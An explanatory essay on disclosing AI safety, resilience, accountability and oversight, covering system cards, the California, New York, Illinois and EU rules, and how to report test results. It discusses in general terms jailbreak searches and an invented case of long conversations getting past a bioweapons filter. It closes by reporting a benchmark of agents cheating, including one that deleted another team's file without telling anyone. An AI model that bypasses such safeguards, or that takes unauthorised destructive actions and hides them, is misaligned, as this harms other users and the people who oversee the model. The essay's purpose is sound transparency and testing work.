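# Disclosing the safety, resilience, accountability and oversight of AI systems to customers, regulators and the public

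## What AI disclosure is and what its readers need from it

AI disclosure is the information about an AI system that its developer or deployer gives to people outside the organisation, by choice or because a law requires it. The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use, as a hospital does with a tool it buys to summarise patients' notes. Disclosures range from a line on a website to technical reports of more than 200 pages, and some go only to a government office. Researchers proposed the practice around 2018, and the large AI companies now publish a disclosure document with most of their important models.

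Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page contains a typical short disclosure: "Our frontier models undergo rigorous evaluations." (Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time.) There is no reason to think this sentence is false, and the page links to reports with the results. But suppose a reader has only the sentence.

A hospital buyer considering an AI model wants to know whether anyone tested it on clinical text, how often it left out something important, and whether the results apply to the version her hospital will get. She cannot learn this from a claim that the testing was "rigorous". According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), hospitals, schools and public agencies often cannot see a model's risks, how its developer tested it, or what changed between versions. A regulator would ask which tests the company ran, what result would have stopped the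 release, and who checked. A patient whose notes go through the model may not know that the hospital uses one.

Sometimes readers get only a brief assurance. In April 2025, after Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document, a spokesperson told reporters that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published one (Fortune, 2025).

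### Four areas and three audiences

Safety covers how likely the system is to cause harm and what people do to prevent it. For the hospital, that might mean how often a summary omits an allergy. Resilience is how well the system keeps working, or fails harmlessly and recovers, under faults, attacks and changes, such as an outage of the supplier's servers. Accountability covers who decides about the system, who must answer for it, and what happens if it does harm. Oversight is supervision by people inside or outside the company who can notice a problem and step in, such as an engineer with authority to halt a release or a doctor who reads every summary before signing it.

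A system can do well in one area and badly in another. A model that passes every safety test still leaves the wards without summaries during an outage, and a company can name a responsible executive who has no way to notice problems. Google DeepMind's sentence is about safety and the next one mentions reliability, but neither helps a reader who wants to know who is accountable for the model or who can switch it off.

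AI disclosures are for customers, regulators and the public, including people affected by a system they did not choose. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed three groups roughly similar to these audiences: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups said accuracy and privacy matter most to them when they use AI, but they differed much more in what they could find. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations and independent audits, and reported whether a tool they used offered them. On a 100-point scale, importance exceeded availability by about 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. System cards are the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Only 29% of users knew of or had used them, compared with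 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers.

The information people wanted also depended on their task. The share of users who put limits on proper use among their three most useful features was 12% for a low-stakes task and 44% for a health question. Among builders who had to choose between models, much as the hospital buyer does, the share who picked at least one item about how the developer runs and checks its system rose from 56% to 77%.

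These figures have limitations. Smith and colleagues recruited most users through a paid online survey platform. Such people probably know more about AI than most, so 29% may well be too high for the general public. The researchers recruited policymakers mainly through their own networks. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available to them, and the gap scores exclude those answers.

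### Explanations and open models

Two other things are also called transparency. One is the explanation of a single decision. If the hospital's software ranks patients by urgency, a patient may ask why it ranked her low, while the hospital asks how often it ranks people wrongly. Disclosure, in the sense used here, covers only the hospital's question, and a good answer to that question may not help the patient.

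The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, covers transparency and explainability in a single principle, adopted in 2019 and since revised, but defines them separately. In *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency means making people aware that they are dealing with AI and giving them meaningful information about how a system is developed, trained and used. Explainability means enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system reached it. The current text asks for plain information about the factors behind an output only "where feasible and useful". The 2019 wording, quoted in full in *Information Flow* (2024) by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, did not have this qualifier.

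A developer that releases an open model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produced. Outsiders can then run and test the model themselves, which is very useful, but the weights do not show where the training data came from or which tests the developer ran. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, though all five release open models. The average for all 13 companies was about 41. Conversely, under the OECD's principle, transparency does not generally require a company to hand over source code or datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

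### The documents

A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a particular model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes such cards as giving "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks across its models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards, and sets out how the company will detect that a model has reached them.

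Contract documentation comes with a customer's purchase and includes material such as instructions, known limits and promises about service. A confidential report goes to a regulator or another trusted body and can contain details too sensitive to publish. An incident report describes an event in which a system caused harm or could have. A securities filing gives investors the facts that matter to the value of their shares, which may include AI risks. Laws now require some of these documents, and companies decide whether to produce the others.

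### Where the documents came from

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that datasets come with a datasheet recording their purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card lists intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and reports performance separately for different groups and settings. They hoped it would help people compare models before choosing one and help policymakers know what to ask. Meta later added the system card for products in which several models work together, though today a "system card" often describes a single model.

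By March 2024, when NTIA published a long report on AI accountability, many developers were issuing these documents and citing Mitchell's paper, but the contents varied widely. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) gives the example of Meta, whose card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, to the half per cent. For Llama 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4. NTIA pointed out that a reader of such documents cannot tell whether a gap means the company is hiding something or does not know.

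Many of the organisations that sent comments to NTIA supported the idea of these documents but doubted how well they work in practice. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership warned that without clear standards companies may leave out key information. Researchers at Berkeley wrote that long cards "are not serving the needs of users or affected people". NTIA largely agreed and called for standard formats with different levels of detail for different readers. Its *Standardize and Encourage Information Production* (2024) adds that anything meant for the public should be in plain language.

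Wan and colleagues found that companies generally publish evaluation results but often describe the method in too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a model was trained on the answers. The average score in their index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to their rewriting many of the indicators in between, but not all of it. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

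### Receive, understand, act, respond

Research outside AI offers a test of whether disclosure works. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied laws that make organisations publish facts for a particular purpose, such as those requiring food labels and reports of toxic pollution. They call this policy targeted transparency. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle" that starts when an organisation publishes something new. Readers have to receive, understand and act on the information. The organisation then has to notice what they did and respond in a way that serves the law's purpose.

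Fung and colleagues use restaurant hygiene grades as their model case. Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, understand it without training and can easily go elsewhere, and the owner soon notices the lost business. Public reports of medical errors have worked much less well. Few patients look at them, because most choose a hospital on the advice of doctors and family, within what their insurance allows, and often in a hurry. Fung and colleagues conclude that information works when it fits into decisions people already make, and when their response fits into decisions the organisation already makes.

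They also distinguish disclosure that has effects from disclosure that achieves its purpose. Some manufacturers responded to pollution reporting requirements by switching to chemicals they did not have to report, which may have been more toxic. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the tests whose results it publishes.

Disclosure can work without every step of the cycle. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public or the press had reacted, apparently because they expected people to read the disclosures.

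Google DeepMind's sentence meets only the first two steps. Anyone can find it and understand it, but nobody can use it to choose a supplier, because competitors write much the same thing. In the abstract of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic announces "a wide range of safety evaluations". The detail further into a card can be much more useful. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It added that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text placed ahead of every conversation, improved the results on its own website. An engineer at the hospital can write similar instructions and test whether they work on her wards.

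A reader first has to find the relevant passage in a document of more than 200 pages. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, which gives that page count, advises confused readers to ask Fable, Opus or Sol, all of which are AI models. Most people will depend on somebody else to do the reading. Weil and colleagues give such intermediaries an important part in the cycle, and they are beginning to appear for AI. One is a centre at the research institute Simula, whose *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. System cards can therefore still be useful even though 71% of users in the Smith survey did not know about them, provided that somebody reads them on users' behalf.

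Disclosure does not suit every problem, however good the document. In *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil list conditions for success. People must agree on how to measure the risk, readers must have a real choice, and it must be acceptable that some people end up safer than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and leaving the decision to drivers, because the lead harmed children who had no say in what anyone bought. Similarly, when an AI system's failures harm people other than the customer, telling the customer about the risk does little for those people, and a regulator with the power to act on the information may do much more.

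### Seeing and governing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford are more sceptical. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), they argue that people too easily equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. A company can publish so much that readers miss the important information. Exposure only changes the behaviour of those who can be shamed, and the trade in personal data has so far continued despite a great deal of it. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, which suits the organisation more than it suits them.

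The two accounts overlap a good deal, since the action cycle also requires more than making information visible, but they differ over the remedy. Fung and his co-authors think that better timing, formats and measures can repair many failures. Ananny and Crawford's argument implies that a better format changes little where readers have no power over the company. *Transparent to whom?* goes further, concluding that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, and that a company cannot create one by improving its documents.

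Ananny and Crawford also recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around it, as well as inside it. In the hospital, whether a bad summary hurts a patient depends both on the model's error rate and on whether the doctor who signs it has four minutes or forty seconds to read it. The developer does not know how long the doctor has, so some of what the patient needs to know can only come from the hospital. NTIA similarly observed that companies that lack information about where and how customers use their systems may make inaccurate claims about them, or fail to mention limits that matter in those settings.

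## Choosing what to tell customers, regulators and the public

A disclosure works better when the company starts from the decisions its readers face, rather than from material it already has, such as test results and internal policies. Fung and his colleagues found that information has effects when it fits into decisions people already make.

The hospital buyer decides whether to buy the summary tool, which wards may use it, and how closely doctors must check its work. A regulator decides whether to ask questions, open an investigation or restrict the model. A patient has fewer choices, but she can check her discharge letter for mistakes, object to the use of the tool on her notes, or complain. Journalists, researchers and voters may never use the tool, but they judge whether the company behaves acceptably and sometimes press for new laws.

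The writer lists each decision alongside the facts that could change it. One way to find these facts is to imagine how different answers would affect the decision. If the tool leaves an allergy out of one summary in 10,000, the buyer might let doctors rely on it for routine cases. If it does so in one in 200, she would make them read the original notes as well, which removes most of the reason for buying the tool. The documents she receives should therefore include the omission rate, but they probably don't need to mention an AI ethics committee unless it can stop a release.

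Often the company will not have the fact. It may have measured omissions only in English, or only for an earlier version of the system. It should say so in the disclosure, so that readers do not suspect it of hiding a result.

The last choice is which channel to use. Anyone can read a public page, including competitors and attackers, and anyone can later hold the company to it. A contract document can describe the customer's own version and setting, and may entitle the customer to compensation if it is wrong, but patients will probably never see it. The value of a confidential filing depends on whether the office that receives it has staff who understand it and powers to act on it.

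A sensible default is to disclose each fact through the widest channel that does no specific harm. The developer can disclose the same fact through several channels, with a different amount of detail in each. It doesn't know who the patients are, so it can give the hospital a paragraph for its leaflets, but the hospital has to hand them out.

### What California requires

The law settles some of these choices in advance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) trace its approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to check.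 (One of the study's authors now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the filings.)

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders cannot easily tell which models are above the computing threshold, because many developers do not publish how much computing they used. The Legislature has told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

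The risk disclosures that SB 53 requires concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A missing allergy falls far below this threshold, and the hospital buyer could read every document the law requires without learning anything about accuracy on clinical text.

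California requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. California does not set the thresholds, so a company can choose undemanding ones and still comply, provided it publishes them and keeps to them.

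Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the model's release. Smaller developers have to report only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the report. If the law had applied in April 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google could not lawfully have released the model while promising a report later.

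Releasing a model here means making it available to third parties for something other than development or evaluation, so a company that keeps a model for its own use does not have to publish a transparency report. But it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public records law because, according to the Legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety.

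A company may redact its published documents only to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. The law firm ZwillGen warns that redacting too much to protect trade secrets may make the disclosures less effective.

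The rule does not require a company to explain what it leaves out of a summary, though. The transparency report only has to summarize the risk assessments, and omitting an awkward result from a summary does not count as a redaction. Someone judging the report should check whether it includes every assessment promised in the company's own framework. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban may cover the worst omissions, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

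### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were not specific enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments that followed aligned the RAISE Act with California's law. Illinois then passed a similar act, SB 315. All three states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

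| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers file a disclosure statement with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Explicit exemption for university research | No | Yes | No |

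The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the state's incident deadline comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party Audits* (2026). KPMG (2026) compares the three laws' exemptions in a table.

New York's disclosure statement mostly identifies who is behind the company. The New York State Legislature requires the developer's business names and offices, three contacts for official questions and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, which it must renew every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has already opened.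 A company also needs the New York office's agreement to provide internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California it only has to notify the state.

A small difference in wording may matter more. In California the framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic. The New York text, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* reproduces, requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. A general statement of intentions might therefore satisfy California's requirement but not New York's. Nobody knows yet how much detail either state will require, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices California must make early. A company that wants a single framework for all three states would be wise to write it to New York's standard.

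These laws largely require what the leading companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the states' more ambitious proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law modelled on existing practice will not improve the best disclosures much, but it makes it harder for companies to become less open, as some did between 2024 and 2025.

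### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act divides information by audience more explicitly than the American laws do, and its instructions for deployers come closest to what the hospital buyer needs. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures that let people oversee it. The Act treats software that ranks emergency patients by urgency as high-risk, but a tool that only summarises notes may well not be.

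Hospitals cannot insist on these instructions yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 27 will also require some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system, and to notify the authorities of the results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives December 2027 as the date for this duty too, and reports that the European Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Until the high-risk duties apply, a buyer who wants the information listed in Article 13 has to ask for it in the contract, and the article is a good checklist for doing so.

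The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, including the training process and evaluation results, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of most open models are exempt from the documentation duties but must still publish the summary.

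Further duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose such a risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that this threshold is a tenth of the American one. A model can therefore fall outside all three state laws and still be subject to the EU's heaviest duties.

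The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its documentation form marks which items may go to the AI Office, national authorities, or companies building on the model. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code therefore gives the regulator much more information than California's law does, but may give the public less.

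The Commission is using its position to ask for more information. Uuk reports that it recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. A company drafting a filing could usefully answer such questions before anyone asks them.

### Good reasons and excuses

Companies usually withhold information for security, to prevent misuse, to protect trade secrets, or to protect their reputation. The first three are good reasons. A map of the servers that hold a model's weights would help a thief, a set of prompts that reliably defeat a safety filter would help people misuse the model, and a description of a new training method would help a competitor copy the method. But a company that is merely embarrassed by a result is likely to cite one of these reasons too, so readers learn little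 from the stated reason alone.

Before a company withholds a fact, it helps to ask who could use it and for what. The answer has to be specific, such as "someone could use these prompts to get past the filter" rather than "security reasons". It also shows how much the company needs to remove. If the prompts are dangerous, the company can withhold them and still publish how often they worked. Trade secrecy rarely justifies withholding a failure rate, since a competitor cannot build anything with it.

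Information too dangerous to publish is usually important enough to tell a regulator or the affected customers, so a company that has told nobody probably has a different motive for withholding it. The company should also be able to name a date or an event, such as a repair, after which it will reconsider publishing it. Past behaviour can also reveal the motive. If a company published its filter's success rate when it was 99% but says the same measure is too sensitive to publish at 90%, it is protecting its reputation.

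A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more faults than one that barely tests them, so publishing only the number of faults would hurt the more careful developer's reputation. This is a reason to publish the number of tests as well, rather than to withhold both numbers.

### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and had consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

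The public did get some useful facts. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, and that they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

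Someone who runs a bank's computer systems can act on this, because it gives her a strong reason to bring forward the bank's own move and a date to compare hers with. She cannot tell which systems to move first, because that depends on which algorithms are weak. Bitcoin owners learned less. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it.

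The companies had a very good reason to withhold the methods, since an attacker could use them against systems that will take years to replace. They also told an authority that can act, and gave everyone else advice that works without the details. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when the danger was smaller. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

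Because of the secrecy, the public can't test the December findings or have experts examine them. A cryptographer's blog post about the July results, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because anyone given the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. Subtler results need expert scrutiny even when they come with a computer-checked proof. The companies could perhaps prove a complete break by publishing a forged signature without the method, but that would reveal which algorithm they had broken.

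The case for withholding the dates is weaker. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without dates nobody outside can judge whether a day or three months passed. There may be a security reason, such as that the dates would show which model made the discovery, but the companies do not give one. They also do not say when they will publish the methods. They warn that other laboratories may make similar discoveries. This is a reason to move quickly, but it also means secrecy may not protect anyone for long.

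Telling the government first did not guarantee a clear message either. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief, Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Organisations that share a secret need to agree on the public wording before any of them makes a statement.

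### One weakness in three versions

In an invented example, a large developer has a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. After the model is released, the developer's testers make 500 attempts to get past the filter in short conversations, and 5 succeed. They make another 500 that spread the request over a long conversation, and 60 succeed. When conversations are limited to 20 messages, only 10 in 500 of these spread-out attempts succeed. A better filter should be ready in March.

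One customer runs a study app for biology students on this model and has to decide whether to change it. The developer sends its customers this notice:

> Our biological weapons filter is weaker in long conversations. Until we replace it in March, please limit conversations to 20 messages. In our tests, this limit reduced successful attempts to bypass the filter from 60 in 500 to 10 in 500. If your software sends each request separately, you do not need to change anything. Please keep this notice confidential.

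The study app's engineers can apply the limit the same afternoon. The hospital, whose software sends one patient's notes at a time, can see that it doesn't need to do anything. But the notice leaves out how close the developer came to withdrawing the model, which a customer choosing between suppliers would like to know. It also reveals the weakness to hundreds of companies. Removing the notice's first sentence would hardly help, since anyone can guess why a developer wants shorter conversations.

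A regulator has to decide whether the developer's response is good enough:

> On 9 November our testers found that they could get past our biological weapons filter in 60 of 500 attempts using long conversations, compared with 5 of 500 using short ones. We attach the test method and transcripts of the successful attempts. Our framework requires us to withdraw the model if 75 in 500 attempts succeed. On 12 November our head of safety decided to keep the model available but limit conversations in our own app to 20 messages. We cannot impose the limit on the 310 customers who connect directly, and only 40 of them have confirmed that they use it. We will send new results by 15 March.

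This is the fullest version, and its most important sentence is probably the one about the 40 customers. However, it is not open to outside criticism. No independent biologist can object that 75 is far too high, so the problem will go unnoticed unless the regulator's staff catch it.

In California, the developer may also have no obvious place to report the weakness. SB 53 provides for confidential summaries about internal use and for reports of critical safety incidents, and an unexploited weakness in a released model fits neither category. The developer does not have to publish a new transparency report unless the model changes substantially, but an old claim about the filter could become misleading if it stays online. In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code's safety chapter would have to update its report to the AI Office if the discovery seriously undermined its case that the risk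 was acceptable.

The public version has to be safe for an attacker to read:

> We have found a type of conversation in which 60 of 500 test attempts got past our filter against biological weapons requests, compared with 5 of 500 in other conversations. A temporary measure in our own app reduces this to 10 of 500. Most companies that connect to our model directly have not yet confirmed that they use the measure. We plan to replace the filter by March. We are not describing the conversations because that would help people repeat the attempts.

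Researchers cannot repeat the test from this disclosure, and a student cannot use it to find out whether her study app has the temporary measure. But she can ask the app's makers, and in March a journalist can ask the developer whether the new filter is ready. The statement "we continually strengthen our safeguards" would be equally true, but it would give them little to ask about.

The safest approach is to write the regulator's version first and cut it down for customers and the public. The writer then knows what each audience is missing, and a leak is less likely to reveal contradictions between the versions. Once the new filter works, the developer has much less reason to hide the method and can publish the full account, unless other companies' filters have the same weakness. Those companies should hear about it before the public does.

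## How to report safety

A useful safety statement lets a reader estimate how often a system will cause a particular harm in her own setting. The maker of the hospital's summary tool might write something like this (the figures are invented):

> We measured how often version 4.2 of the summary tool leaves out a drug allergy. Two pharmacists compared 3,000 summaries with the original English notes for adult patients at four hospitals. The tool left out an allergy in 6 summaries (0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 0.4%). We had decided before the test not to release the tool if the rate could be above 0.5%. We left the automatic allergy check on, as it is for customers. We did not test children's notes, handwritten notes or notes longer than 40 pages.

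The statement covers the harm, the version, the method, the number of trials, the result with its uncertainty, the threshold, the safeguards and the gaps in the testing. It is short enough to go into a contract. The 0.2% figure is less useful to the buyer if any of these parts is missing.

A safety report must define a harm narrowly enough that its occurrences can be counted. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader of that sentence alone cannot tell whether failures fell from 20% to 10% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. A company making such a comparison should put both rates next to it.

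The version tested matters because developers often change a model in the last weeks before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of biological risks that began on 26 October, three weeks before the model came out. SecureBio tested the same underlying model with several sets of safeguards. With OpenAI's separate screening software turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. Because all these results describe GPT-6.2 Astra, readers need to know the variant and the date to interpret any of them.

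Testers have good reason to turn safeguards off, since this shows what someone could do with the model after getting past them, but they have to disclose it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does so in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warning that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

Safeguards can also change which model a customer gets. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, the company automatically sends many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models when its safeguards flag them. If the hospital's tool ran on Fable 5.2 and a patient's notes about an unusual infection triggered the safeguard, a weaker model might write the summary, and an omission rate measured only on Fable 5.2 would not cover it.

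Effort is harder to report than the number of trials. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any topic. That much computing, about 80 years on a single chip, makes a careless search unlikely. But readers learn little from the hours unless they also know what the search found and whether it was still finding new jailbreaks when it stopped.

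Companies are most reluctant to list what they did not test, although doing so takes very little work. In an earlier assessment of OpenAI models, SecureBio disclosed that it had not systematically tried to jailbreak them, so it was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. OpenAI took a weaker approach with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model built from GPT-5.5. It left out results from other areas, reasoning that the two models' abilities there were "comparable" and that both had received the same safety training. OpenAI may well be right, but extra training in one area can change behaviour in others, and repeating a few tests would have settled the question.

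### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the pharmacists had checked only 300 summaries and found no omissions. Reporting a failure rate of zero would be misleading, because 300 checks can easily miss a rare failure.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a single success is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that still gives *n* successes in a row at least a 5% chance, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

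If a system completes 300 test trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a system that people use a million times a day, that would mean about 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

A writer can also use the rule in reverse, to find how much testing a claim needs. To say that the tool omits an allergy in at most one summary in 200, the company needs 600 trials with no omissions. To say at most one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 such trials, which is a lot of work for two pharmacists. If the company cannot run that many, it should make a weaker claim.

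The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and safety tests often break both assumptions. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 26%. Many tests also use unusually difficult or hostile requests. If a system receives a million requests a day and only one in 10,000 resembles those in the test, a 1% failure rate on the test means about one such failure a day, rather than 10,000. The company has to say how it chose the trials, because otherwise readers cannot use the result to estimate how often the system will fail in real use.

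When a test finds some failures, the writer should give an interval for the failure rate. The developer in the earlier example got past its biological weapons filter in 60 of 500 attempts, or 12%, and its threshold for withdrawing the model was 75 in 500, or 15%. The 95% interval for 60 in 500 runs from about 9% to 15%, so the filter passed, but its true failure rate could be at the threshold. A company should decide in advance whether the measured rate or the top of the interval has to stay below the threshold. If it decides afterwards, it will be tempted to pick whichever lets it release the model.

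### What a customer can learn from a cheating rate

On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat to complete ordinary work. The score in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

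| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
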